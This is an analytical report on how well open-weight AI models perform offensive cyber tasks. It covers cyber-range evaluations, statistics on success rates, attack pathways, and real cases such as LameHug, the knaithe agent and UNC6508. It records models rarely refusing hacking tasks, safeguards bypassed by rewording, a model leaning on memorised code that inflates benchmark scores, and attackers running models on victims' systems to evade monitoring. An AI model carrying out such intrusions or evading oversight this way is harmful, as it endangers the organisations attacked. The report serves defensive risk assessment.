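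The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks, using 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on each other and recover when something failed. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that it completed three of the scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it still trailed the leading models.

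Irregular also found a problem with how people measure flaw-finding. It planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts the firm examined, the model drew on its memory of the original code, sometimes for an early clue and sometimes only to confirm what it had already found. Real flaws have usually been in the code from the start, so a model that remembers the program has no clean version to compare it with. Tests like this one may therefore overstate how many new flaws a model would find. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so this problem doesn't necessarily make open models look closer to closed ones than they are.

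### Kimi K3.1 Pro and three harder networks

On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new ranges with better security than The Last Ones. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, while Mythos 5 dates from June. Both models used the same agent framework and standard hacking tools, and AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off.

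The first range, Doing Life, is a small company network with the sort of protection that official guidance recommends as a minimum, including antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. On average, Kimi reached step 20 and Mythos 5 reached step 19.

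In Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside the network with no password and can attack only a website that AISI deliberately left vulnerable. The machines behind the website are patched, and the user accounts have fewer privileges. Kimi broke through once in ten attempts. Mythos 5 got as far as step 21 of 23 but never finished.

The third range, Zero Energy, has no planted route for the attacker to find, and a security review found no known way in. Neither model completed it in 12 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in every run they finished.

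Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. That figure excludes failed runs, which an attacker would also have to pay for. If a failed attempt costs the same as a successful one, an attacker who succeeds three times in ten spends about $140 per success, and one who succeeds once in ten spends about $420. Both sums are still trivial compared with a skilled hacker's wages or the ransom a criminal might demand.

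### Three successes in ten

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than Mythos 5, but ten attempts are far too few to show that it is better. A 95% confidence interval gives the true success rates for which the observed result would not be surprising. These are the intervals for the December ranges, calculated with the exact binomial method.

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 95% interval | Mythos 5 | 95% interval |
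|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0% to 26% | 0 of 12 | 0% to 26% |

On Doing Life, the two intervals overlap almost completely. Even if both models had a true success rate of 25%, their results over ten attempts each would differ by at least one success 79% of the time. If one model succeeded twice in ten attempts, the other would have to succeed eight times for the difference to be statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, 5% level). AISI would need about 290 attempts per model to reliably distinguish a true success rate of 30% from one of 20%.

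Because of the same uncertainty, the test did not show that the models are equal, and one could be twice as good as the other. The average number of steps helps somewhat because it also uses information from the failed attempts, and the models were close on that measure too. "Comparable" is a fair description if it isn't taken to mean "identical".

Twelve failures in 12 attempts at Zero Energy are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%, although a model with that rate would be unlikely to fail every time. A criminal who can make a thousand attempts would care about success rates well below what 12 attempts can detect.

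Even a larger sample shows only that the two models are close, not which is better. Anthropic counted 50 working exploits by GLM-5.3 and 56 by Mythos Preview. Assuming each model made 410 attempts, their success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 percentage points in GLM-5.3's favour to 6 in Mythos Preview's. If many of the attempts involved the same flaws, the uncertainty is larger still.

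### Why the lag estimates differ

In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged four to seven months behind closed ones, and in December it said the gap had broadly stayed the same. Epoch AI's October estimate was six to seven months. These estimates are closer than they look, because there are several reasonable ways to measure the gap.

How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends first on the kind of test. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's narrow tasks and nearly seven on its cyber range. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5, which was two months older, on CyberGym, but on ExploitBench it only came close to Mythos Preview, which was four months older. On Irregular's scenarios, GLM-5.3 followed a trend that closed models had begun with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Kimi K3 first finished The Last Ones three months after a closed model had, but it produced no full exploits when Mythos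 Preview had already produced 21. Even two benchmarks for the same general skill can rank models differently. In an earlier CAISI comparison, Kimi K2 Thinking beat OpenAI's gpt-oss by 50.5 to 42.2 on one benchmark and lost by 40.0 to 49.5 on the other.

The choice of dates matters almost as much. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, but its weights weren't released until November, so the lag was roughly five months for anyone who wanted to run it privately. A lag also keeps growing until a better open-weight model appears. Mythos Preview was about four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and about six months old when Epoch AI published its estimate in mid-October. This difference is enough to explain a two-month gap between estimates.

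Scores also depend on how testers run the model. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 earned 4.30 of 16 points (27%) on ExploitBench when it worked alone and 5.51 (34%) with occasional hints. CAISI measured 40.7% for the same model, using its own version of the test with automatic prompts to continue. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models. It made no special effort to get the best out of them, though a motivated attacker might well do so.

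All of these estimates measure the lag from the closed model's release. Companies usually have a model for some time before they release it, so open-weight models are further behind the best model in existence than the estimates suggest. The release date matters more for defenders, since most of them can't use a model before then.

Open-weight models can become riskier even if their lag stays the same. In July, AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. By December, they had repeated much of that progress after about the usual delay, and were much more capable as a result.

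### How often did the safeguards hold?

The models rarely or never refused the hacking tasks that AISI, CAISI and Irregular gave them. Only openly malicious requests met with frequent refusals.

| Model | Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 30 openly malicious requests | Refused most |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 10 exploit-writing tasks | Refused none |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AI Security Institute | 70 narrow tasks | Refused occasionally |
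| Kimi K3 | UK AISI / CAISI | ExploitBench and The Last Ones | Safeguards did not prevent the attempts |
| GLM-5.3 | Irregular | 13 attack scenarios | Refused none |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic | Simulated misuse | Safeguards failed 64% to 100% of the time |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI | Three ranges | Refused none |

Z.ai had clearly trained GLM-5.2 to refuse some requests. The model turned down most requests that stated a criminal purpose, and published methods of getting around its refusals often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI simply gave it the tools and asked it to build an exploit, so refusals of this kind mainly stop people who state a criminal purpose.

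CAISI says these rates are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only what users can achieve by rewording their requests. According to Le Fil IA, unrestricted versions of GLM-5.3 were already circulating online in September.

When comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed US models, AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. A customer with an ordinary account would therefore get less help from those models than their scores suggest. Kimi K3.1 Pro lacks such safeguards, so an attacker can use all of its ability.

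### From simulated networks to real ones

The ranges make the attacker's job easier in several ways. Nobody monitors the network, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI planted a route in The Last Ones and both versions of Doing Life, but a real network may not have one. The three December ranges also lack the cloud services that most companies now rely on.

Alarms could greatly reduce a model's success rate. If each of the 23 steps in Doing Life carried a 5% chance (an invented figure) that a defender would notice and shut the intruder out, the chance of getting through all 23 unnoticed would be 31%. A model that succeeds in 30% of its attempts on the undefended range would then succeed in about 9%. At 10% per step, its success rate would fall below 3%. This assumes that the model doesn't learn to avoid detection. AISI's results don't show whether it would, because these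 ranges don't penalize noisy attacks.

Even a 3% success rate would be useful to a criminal who doesn't care which company he breaks into. At $42 an attempt, 1,000 attempts would cost $42,000 and yield about 30 break-ins. The same rate would be poor for someone who wants to get into one particular power company, because the first failed attempt may alert the defenders. The results are therefore better evidence of the danger to the many small organisations with weak security than of the danger to any chosen target.

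In other respects, the ranges underestimate what attackers could do. The models worked alone, while a real attacker can step in when the model gets stuck, fine-tune it for the job or use another model for the parts it does badly. Many real networks are also less secure than Doing Life. For example, a clinic with one part-time technician may have no antivirus software on half its machines, and an alarm may go unchecked over a weekend.

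Results on the Zero Energy range show how much ordinary good security still helps. With no known flaw to exploit, neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed an attack. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have already broken into it, as AISI reported in early December, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind the best closed ones, counting from AISI's report, then sometime between April and July anyone will be able to download a model that can break into Zero Energy.

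## How could a capable model lead to a major cyber incident?

Most break-ins never become major incidents. An intruder copies files or locks computers, and the harm is mostly limited to one organisation. The few attacks that did far more damage show what an attacker needs besides access, and so where an AI model could help.

### WannaCry, NotPetya and Colonial Pipeline

In May 2017 WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and it spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Its makers, whom the US and British governments identified as North Korean, used an exploit that the US National Security Agency had built and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had put online, so they did not have to find the flaw themselves. The attack led England's health service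 to cancel about 19,000 appointments. Estimates of the worldwide cost run as high as $4 billion, but the attackers collected only about $140,000 in ransoms.

NotPetya followed a month later. Russian military intelligence broke into the maker of a Ukrainian accounting program and sent its customers malicious code disguised as a routine update. The code then used stolen passwords and the same leaked exploit to spread through company networks. It looked like ransomware but destroyed data permanently. The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, and the White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

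Colonial Pipeline carried nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. In May 2021 the DarkSide ransomware gang got into its network by using a leaked password for an old account that had no second login check. The ransomware hit the company's office computers and never reached the pipeline's controls, but managers shut the pipeline down for about five days as a precaution, and petrol stations across the south-east ran dry. The company paid a ransom of $4.4 million, and the US Justice Department later recovered roughly half of it.

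None of these attackers is known to have needed a newly discovered flaw. A model that writes exploits could have replaced the exploits leaked from the NSA, but it would not have helped DarkSide, which already had a password.

The leak is also the closest precedent for publishing a model's weights, since nobody could withdraw the exploit once it was online. But the exploit worked against only one flaw, so anyone who installed Microsoft's update was safe from it. If an open-weight model can write exploits, attackers can use it to write another for a different flaw.

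### The weakest of five stages

An attack has roughly five stages. The attacker finds a flaw, writes an exploit for it, gets into a network, spreads through it, and finally does damage or collects money. An attack that needs all five fails if any one of them fails, so the chances multiply. Suppose a gang has an 80% chance at each stage, and that success at one stage doesn't affect the others:

*0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 33%*

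Now suppose the gang is bad at writing exploits and has only a 20% chance at that stage:

*0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 8%*

If a model raises the gang's chance of success at exploit-writing from 20% to 80%, the whole attack becomes four times as likely to succeed. If it instead makes the gang perfect at a stage it already did well, the attack's chance of success rises only from 8% to 10%. Making the gang perfect at all four of the other stages would raise it only to 20%. A model therefore matters most when it improves a gang's weakest stage, so the same model can help some gangs far more than others.

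Repeated attempts can also make a weak stage more likely to succeed. If the gang gets five independent tries at writing the exploit, its chance at that stage rises from 20% to 67%, and the chance for the whole attack rises to 28%. The gang can fail repeatedly at this stage without consequence because it is working on its own computers, where no one is watching. But once it is inside a victim's network, a failed attempt may set off an alarm and end the attack. Models that can make many attempts at low cost should therefore help most with finding flaws and writing exploits, and the evidence so far fits that expectation.

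### What models speed up, and what still limits attackers

AI agents can already find serious flaws without human help. An agent built by Hacktron AI found a flaw in software from the security company BeyondTrust, and US authorities warned about the flaw in February. Greig reports in *Google* (2026) that Google saw one group exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within a week. The agent worked for defenders, but attackers also used what it found. Still, a flaw is only valuable to attackers if they can reach it and if worthwhile victims use the software.

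There are also more exploits in circulation. VulnCheck, a security firm that tracks software flaws, had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and analyses by mid-August 2026, about 40% ahead of the previous year's pace. But Peterson (2026) writes in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-generated exploits are now common for high-profile flaws. VulnCheck's most common reason for rejecting a submission is that it contains no exploit code. A beginner may waste days on a fake that an expert would spot quickly.

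Models can also get into networks, at least weakly defended ones, and have done so in simulations. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes one real campaign in which agents running on an open-weight model broke into 395 organisations. Installing software updates promptly and requiring a second login check stop many such attempts. Attackers with a stolen password may not need a model to get in.

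Most of the evidence about AI agents spreading through networks comes from simulated networks that nobody was monitoring. A worm such as WannaCry copies itself much faster than an agent can work out its next step, but the worm can do only what its makers planned for. An agent could adapt to an unfamiliar network, which might let it continue where a worm would stop. Defenders can limit both by dividing a network into sections, so that an intruder in a hospital's mail system can't reach its scanners.

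It is hardest to see how a model would help with the last stage, profiting from the attack. A model can draft a ransom demand, but it can't make the victim pay or stop the police from tracing the money. WannaCry caused billions of dollars in damage but earned its makers very little by comparison. These difficulties restrain criminals, but not attackers who only want to destroy things, such as the Russians behind NotPetya, who didn't need to negotiate with anyone.

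### Four pathways

These stages can combine into a major incident in several ways, and the actors and obstacles differ.

| Pathway | Likely actor | Capability the actor lacks | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using known flaws inside the patch gap | Criminal gangs | The skill to turn a fix into an exploit within days | Reaching many victims before they update |
| Finding new flaws | States and rich gangs | Enough expert researchers | Defenders searching the same code with the same tools |
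| Many intrusions at once, or one through a shared supplier | Ransomware gangs | Enough people to run the intrusions, or a way into the supplier | Victims raising the alarm, and collecting the money |
| Sabotage of physical infrastructure | States | Detailed knowledge of a particular plant | Safety systems and staff who can work by hand |

### Firefox and the patch gap

Epoch AI's Firefox experiment is the best evidence on the patch gap. Mozilla disguises security fixes in Firefox's public source code as ordinary improvements. Ament and colleagues tested whether an unsophisticated hacker could use GLM-5.3 to identify these fixes before users received them.

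The model had the current version of Firefox, a few simple tools and whatever information was public on the day of release. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* that after one initial instruction the model worked without further help and chose which flaws to attack. It had 48 hours per attempt, and its fastest success took about 12 hours. It successfully attacked six versions, which were all the versions Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October.

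The $1,000 per attack is the price of one more exploit once the setup works. The whole project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic test environment. A real attacker would also have to pay for at least some of the preparation.

The six successes are also not fully independent. Three of the versions were minor updates to the other three, and every attack on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the model found again in each attempt. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it, and the researchers expect the new version to be harder to attack. They also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome. These failed, but the researchers don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe.

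None of the companies that provided access to GLM-5.3, including Z.ai, blocked any of the work. An attacker could perhaps have done the same work through a commercial service, so private use of the weights made little difference in this experiment.

Mass harm would take much more than a working exploit. The exploit works only on people who visit the malicious page, and it doesn't spread by itself as WannaCry did. Firefox has about 200 million users. If the page somehow reached one in a thousand of them, it could steal files and passwords from 200,000 people, roughly the number of computers WannaCry infected. That would be a serious wave of fraud, but it wouldn't close any hospitals. To cause that kind of damage, the attackers would have to find passwords to important systems in the stolen data and use them in further attacks.

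Attackers would also have to act quickly, because Firefox and Chrome now update every week. If a fix waits a full week for release and the exploit takes two days to build, the attacker has five days left, plus however long each user takes to install the update. An attack on thousands of people would probably attract attention within that time and prompt an emergency fix.

Attackers have much longer with other products. According to Cornelißen, Epoch AI's researchers worry most about routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months to arrive. Keeping source code secret may not help for long, since Anthropic has shown that its closed model Mythos can work out Windows fixes from the compiled program. Nobody at Epoch AI has tested whether an open-weight model can do the same.

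The researchers advise developers to keep fixes private until they can ship them, and to ship them sooner. Once a fix is public, there can be little time to ship it. In August, someone was scanning a proposed security fix for the programming language OCaml ten minutes after a maintainer posted it.

### Did twice as many flaws mean twice as many attacks?

The number of newly published security flaws rose sharply in 2026, which should have helped attackers if a shortage of flaws had been holding them back. Cornelißen reports in *100.000 CVEs* (2026) that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November, while another tracker counted 48,150 for the whole of 2025. In September, experts had forecast a total of 96,000 by the end of the year. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI is responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic's Project Glasswing accounts for only 442 of the flaws, so most of the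 searching is happening elsewhere.

The number of flaws Microsoft fixes each month rose abruptly. It averaged about 100 before June, according to *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026). It was 975 in September and 1,415 in October.

VulnCheck says the share of published flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. Since the number of published flaws has doubled, a constant share means the number exploited has doubled too. Applying that share to the counts above gives about 670 exploited flaws for 2025 and 1,400 for 2026 so far.

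Other counts show a smaller increase. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws confirmed in attacks rose 37%. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by two-thirds. Attackers had already exploited only one of the 1,415 flaws in Microsoft's October release.

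There are good reasons not to rely on the ratio. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, does not divide one count by the other, partly because more organisations can now register flaws. The number of published flaws may therefore have risen for administrative reasons unrelated to attackers. Attackers have also had little time to exploit the flaws published in October and November. Flaws that attackers find and keep secret don't appear in the figures until someone notices an attack.

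Even so, exploitation rose in all the counts, though in most of them it seems to have risen more slowly than disclosure. In July, a VulnCheck researcher said that AI was helping people find flaws more than it was helping them attack through them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Google's researchers think exploitation grew because attackers quickly turned known, high-risk flaws into exploits, rather than because there were many more new flaws. Finding flaws was therefore probably not the main constraint on most attackers. Speed matters more to them, so the patch gap is the more worrying of the two pathways for now.

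The number of exploited flaws is also a poor guide to the chance of a major incident, because one flaw in something that most of the internet uses could matter more than a thousand in obscure products. WannaCry spread through a single flaw in software that hospitals everywhere were running.

### Black October

One such case came in October with PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that Ezra and Zhang say 70% of websites use. News of the flaws leaked before the fix was ready. Attackers were trying to exploit them on Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix came out and four days before the official disclosure, and they had working attacks within three days.

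PHP2Shell was only one of the flaws behind the name "Black October". *Is this the new cyber normal?*, by the developer Silcock (2026), lists eight problems from a single week, one of which became known because somebody posted Linux vulnerabilities in the wrong group chat. Another was a maximum-severity flaw in GitLab, a service where programmers store and manage code. *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers used it against Alpine Linux, an operating system that many companies build their software on.

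The known victims of PHP2Shell include governments. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that hackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network connected to the US government. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a European government body lost scrambled passwords and two-factor authentication secrets in an attack that showed signs of AI agents.

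These are serious breaches, but none of them cut a large population off from a service it depends on. That is some evidence for the optimists, since the flaw was about as widespread as attackers could have hoped for. Lambert takes reports that emergency response teams were under strain as a sign that the system was working. The damage may also have been limited partly because spies got in first. Spies want to stay in a government network unnoticed, so they have every reason not to break anything. NotPetya's makers could have used the same access to shut down essential services.

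### New flaws and the value of secrecy

A flaw that nobody else knows about is the most valuable kind to an attacker, because the victim has no fix to install. Finding one in well-tested software used to take experts, whom intelligence agencies and a few rich gangs could afford. An open-weight model can now do some of that work, as GLM-5.3 did when it found the unpublished Firefox flaw.

But GLM-5.3 found that flaw in every attempt on the latest versions, so other people with the same model would probably have found it too. This increases the danger in the short term, because several attackers may know about the flaw at once. Defenders can also find it if they run the same model on their own code, and can then fix it. Flaws that open-weight models can find should therefore stay secret for less time than flaws that only a few experts can find.

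Researchers at Cisco Talos expect the surge in disclosures of software flaws to level off once AI has worked through the existing stock of old code. That would favour defenders who install fixes, but it wouldn't help a water plant whose control software no longer gets them, because each published flaw will stay unfixed until the plant replaces the software.

### One supplier, forty ports

Today's open-weight models are well suited to the third pathway, because it relies on attempts that take little effort against weak targets. If agents let a ransomware gang run hundreds of intrusions at the same time, they could do more harm than the same number spread over a year, because the specialists who help victims restore their networks can only handle so many cases at once. A hospital whose computers fail can divert ambulances to others nearby, but this may not be possible if ten hospitals in the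 region lose their computers on the same night.

A gang can also reach many victims through one shared supplier. In October 2026 a fairly new ransomware group called n0n broke into a company that provides IT services to the shipping industry. Cimpanu (2026), in *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies*, reports that the group used that access to get into more than 40 port authorities and shipping companies. Software suppliers are also targets. Cisco Talos' *The Q1 vulnerability pulse* (2026) mentions a run of compromises early in the year, including those of the popular programming tools Trivy, LiteLLM and axios.

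Attacking a shared supplier makes a major incident much more likely than attacking its customers separately, even when the expected number of victims is the same. If the gang with an 8% chance of success attacks 40 ports separately, it can expect to get into about three, and the chance that it gets into all 40 is practically zero. If it attacks a supplier with access to all 40, the expected number is still about three, but there is an 8% chance that it gets into all of them at once. A model that raised the gang's chance of success to 33% would raise the risk of that outcome to one in three.

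The number of victims is part of what stops the gang. Any of the forty organisations might detect the intrusion, warn the others and call the police, and the gang has to negotiate with each of them. n0n published its list of victims on 12 October with a final deadline a week later, which left it little time to bargain with more than 40 organisations, although a model could plausibly take over that work.

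### Sabotage, planned and accidental

Sabotage of physical equipment is the hardest pathway. In December 2015, hackers whom the United States later identified as Russian military intelligence officers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They had spent months inside the power companies' networks learning how the systems worked. Staff restored power within about six hours by going to the substations and operating the switches by hand.

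A model could help such attackers understand unfamiliar equipment and shorten the months of study. Its training data won't show how a particular plant has connected its pumps and alarms, so someone still has to get that information from inside. Many plants also have safety systems that work separately from the main controls and shut the equipment down if something goes wrong. A well-staffed intelligence service is therefore a more likely saboteur than a criminal gang, and it is also the kind of attacker that least depends on a free model.

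But Colonial Pipeline lost five days of fuel deliveries without any sabotage. The DarkSide gang attacked its office network, and the company itself shut down the pipeline. DarkSide apparently knew nothing about pipelines, and it said afterwards that it had wanted money and had not meant to cause problems for society. A gang that uses AI agents to run hundreds of such attacks, on companies it has barely researched, is more likely to cause a similar shutdown by accident.

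## Which attacks have already used open-weight models?

Hackers have used open-weight models in real attacks since at least July 2025, mostly for spying and theft. As of early September 2026, researchers had not published a case of a major incident that was clearly the work of an open-weight model. The model did little or no known damage in the cases where its identity is certain, and nobody has publicly established which model the attackers used in the cases with the most visible damage.

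### LameHug and PromptLock

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malicious software called LameHug, which attackers had emailed to Ukrainian government bodies from a hijacked account. Once running on a victim's computer, LameHug sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model returned commands for collecting information about the computer and copying documents. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments consider part of Russian military intelligence.

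LameHug's code contained the model's name, so there is no doubt which model it used. The attackers reached the model through Hugging Face, which could have refused the requests, rather than running it themselves. The model added little to what they could have done alone, since any competent programmer could have written the same commands in advance. It is unclear how much they stole, if anything.

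A month later the security firm ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, which it called the first ransomware powered by AI. PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models at the time, to write code that searched a computer and encrypted its files. ESET had found the program on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking, and knew of no victims. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had built PromptLock to study how AI might run a ransomware attack, and had uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it. PromptLock was never used in an attack, but it still appears in lists of AI attacks.

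By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers were no longer using AI only to save time, and were deploying AI-reliant malware in live operations. In LameHug and PromptLock, the model only wrote pieces of code for a program that followed a fixed plan. The agents in the 2026 cases chose many of their own steps, as did Claude, a closed model, when Chinese state-backed hackers used it in September 2025.

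### The agent that broke into nothing

The best-documented agent running on an open-weight model belonged to a hacker in Zhuhai, China, who uses the name knaithe. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described the case in July 2026. Knaithe connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, a free framework for AI agents, and sent the agent instructions through Telegram.

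Unit 42 recovered the log of one session from 7 May. The log contains no human instructions after the first. The agent first looked for servers with a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 Langflow servers, but the attack needed settings that the vulnerable ones didn't have. The agent then abandoned Langflow, compared ten families of software and switched to n8n, a program for automating office work with 25,209 installations in China alone. It sampled about 100 of them, found three running vulnerable versions and tried to attack them, but they required a login. It then scanned more than 50 others without success.

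The agent did not compromise any systems. Working by hand, knaithe stole data from three organisations, ran commands on 11 other systems and spent several days attacking a Malaysian government body.

Unit 42 considers the agent's failure narrow, because targets with weaker settings would have been open to attack. That may be true, but most hacking tools work against a weak enough target. The log shows that the agent was good at choosing targets and abandoning hopeless ones, which Unit 42 thinks saved hundreds of hours of human work, but not that it could break into a target.

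A closed model may have helped with the attacks that succeeded. Knaithe had also set up Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and given it full access to the folders used to develop exploits. Unit 42 noticed that these folders matched the successful attacks, but it couldn't confirm that Codex had done any of the work, because knaithe had set Codex not to save its conversations. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules, and that it had closed an account it believes was linked to the campaign.

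Published weights made no difference here, because knaithe used DeepSeek through the company's own service.

The case came to light because the agent made a mistake. Knaithe had been careful, emptying folders after use and routing the Western tools through a third party. But when the agent received a command over Telegram, it started a file server in the wrong folder, which exposed the entire workspace to the public internet, including target lists, passwords for online services and the agent's logs. Unit 42 knows which model the agent used only because of this exposure.

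### "The AI of choice for Chinese hackers"

TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, makes the broadest claim about open-weight models. It says Chinese state-linked groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, which carries a Bloomberg story from August 2026.

The story doesn't give the number of attacks or the period they cover. A rise from 10 to 21 or from 1,000 to 2,100 would fit the claim. The story also doesn't show that AI caused the increase. The groups might have hired more people or received new orders, or TeamT5 might have become better at spotting them.

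TeamT5's specific examples are more convincing, because it obtained scripts and logs from the hackers. They are also fairly modest. A group called Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write exploits. Teleboyi used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's web domains, which ordinary scripts can also do. Huapi attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was "likely DeepSeek". The researchers admit they couldn't always identify the model.

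Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, says Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has weak safeguards. Its low running costs also help. TeamT5 had not yet recorded an attack that used the stronger Kimi K3, which it thinks is too expensive for hackers to run. But Moonshot had published K3's weights only about a month earlier. Hackers were still using closed models too. A group called Slime22 used Anthropic's Claude Code to move through a Taiwanese technology company's network after breaking in.

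These examples fit the judgement in Lawfare that attackers can't simply ask an open-weight model to run a whole campaign, though experts can use one to work faster. If state hackers make twice as many attempts and succeed at the same rate, they will break into twice as many places. But most of them are spies, so the extra break-ins may not cause more blackouts or hospital closures.

The security firm Deepwatch describes another campaign by suspected Chinese state hackers, against government systems, supply chains and financial infrastructure in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. According to Deepwatch, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro did the reasoning and Claude Code carried out the commands. Claude Code is an agent framework that also works with other companies' models, so its use doesn't prove that a Claude model, which would be closed, took part.

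### A model on the victim's own computers

In nearly all of these cases, the attackers could have used a closed model in the same way if its developer had failed to stop them. In the one clear exception, Google said in September 2026 that it suspected a China-linked espionage group, UNC6508, of installing an open-weight model inside cloud systems the group had already broken into. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that this let the hackers avoid monitoring by AI companies. An outsider can't install a closed model on a victim's computers without first stealing its weights.

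Running the model this way was even more private than renting computers, because the account belonged to the victim, who also paid the bill. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, points out that only the victim's own security checks were likely to reveal the model. UNC6508 targets academic, medical and military research organisations in North America, which already use a lot of computing power, so an extra AI model may not stand out. Some of the group's earlier break-ins went unnoticed for more than a year.

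The known harm is limited to stolen computing power and whatever the group learned by spying. It is unclear what the model did for the hackers, and Google only suspects that UNC6508 was responsible. Even so, this is the strongest evidence so far that attackers value published weights because no AI company can monitor how they are used.

### How "open-source" was the attack on Taiwan?

In August 2026 the Israeli security firm Dream described an intrusion into Taiwanese government systems that AI agents carried out largely on their own. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026) dates the intrusion to 1–4 July. Starting from one government website, the agents mapped 21 connected systems, took over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. They worked in 12 waves, with up to eight agents active at once. They got in through weak passwords and badly configured login systems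 and needed no previously unknown flaws.

It is unclear whether the attack on a government target in Taiwan used an open-weight model. Dream's report doesn't identify the model, as Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck points out in TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* (2026). Dream says the attackers bypassed the model's safeguards, but that doesn't show whether the model was open or closed. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* says the hackers used "open-source artificial intelligence models", but the open-source programs it names, Hermes and OpenClaw, are agent frameworks, and both can run on closed models. TechRadar refers to "eight open-source AI models", apparently confusing models with the eight agents.

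Hogue-Spears also criticizes Dream for publishing no technical traces that other defenders could search for and no confirmation from the victim. Hogue-Spears adds that Dream claims in its summary that the attackers installed backdoors, but reports in its description of the attack that a login check blocked the attempt.

Tenable says Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attack on 13 August, but TechRadar says the ministry refused to comment. The *Financial Times* had first reported the attack the day before, so TechRadar may have written its article before the ministry spoke. Confirmation that an attack took place would not verify every detail in Dream's account.

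Some reports also overstated the harm. TechRadar writes that the attack "hit" Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, but in the passage CyberScoop quotes, Dream says only that the agents scanned these organisations for weaknesses. The stolen personnel records are still a serious loss, because a foreign intelligence service could use them to find officials to recruit or threaten.

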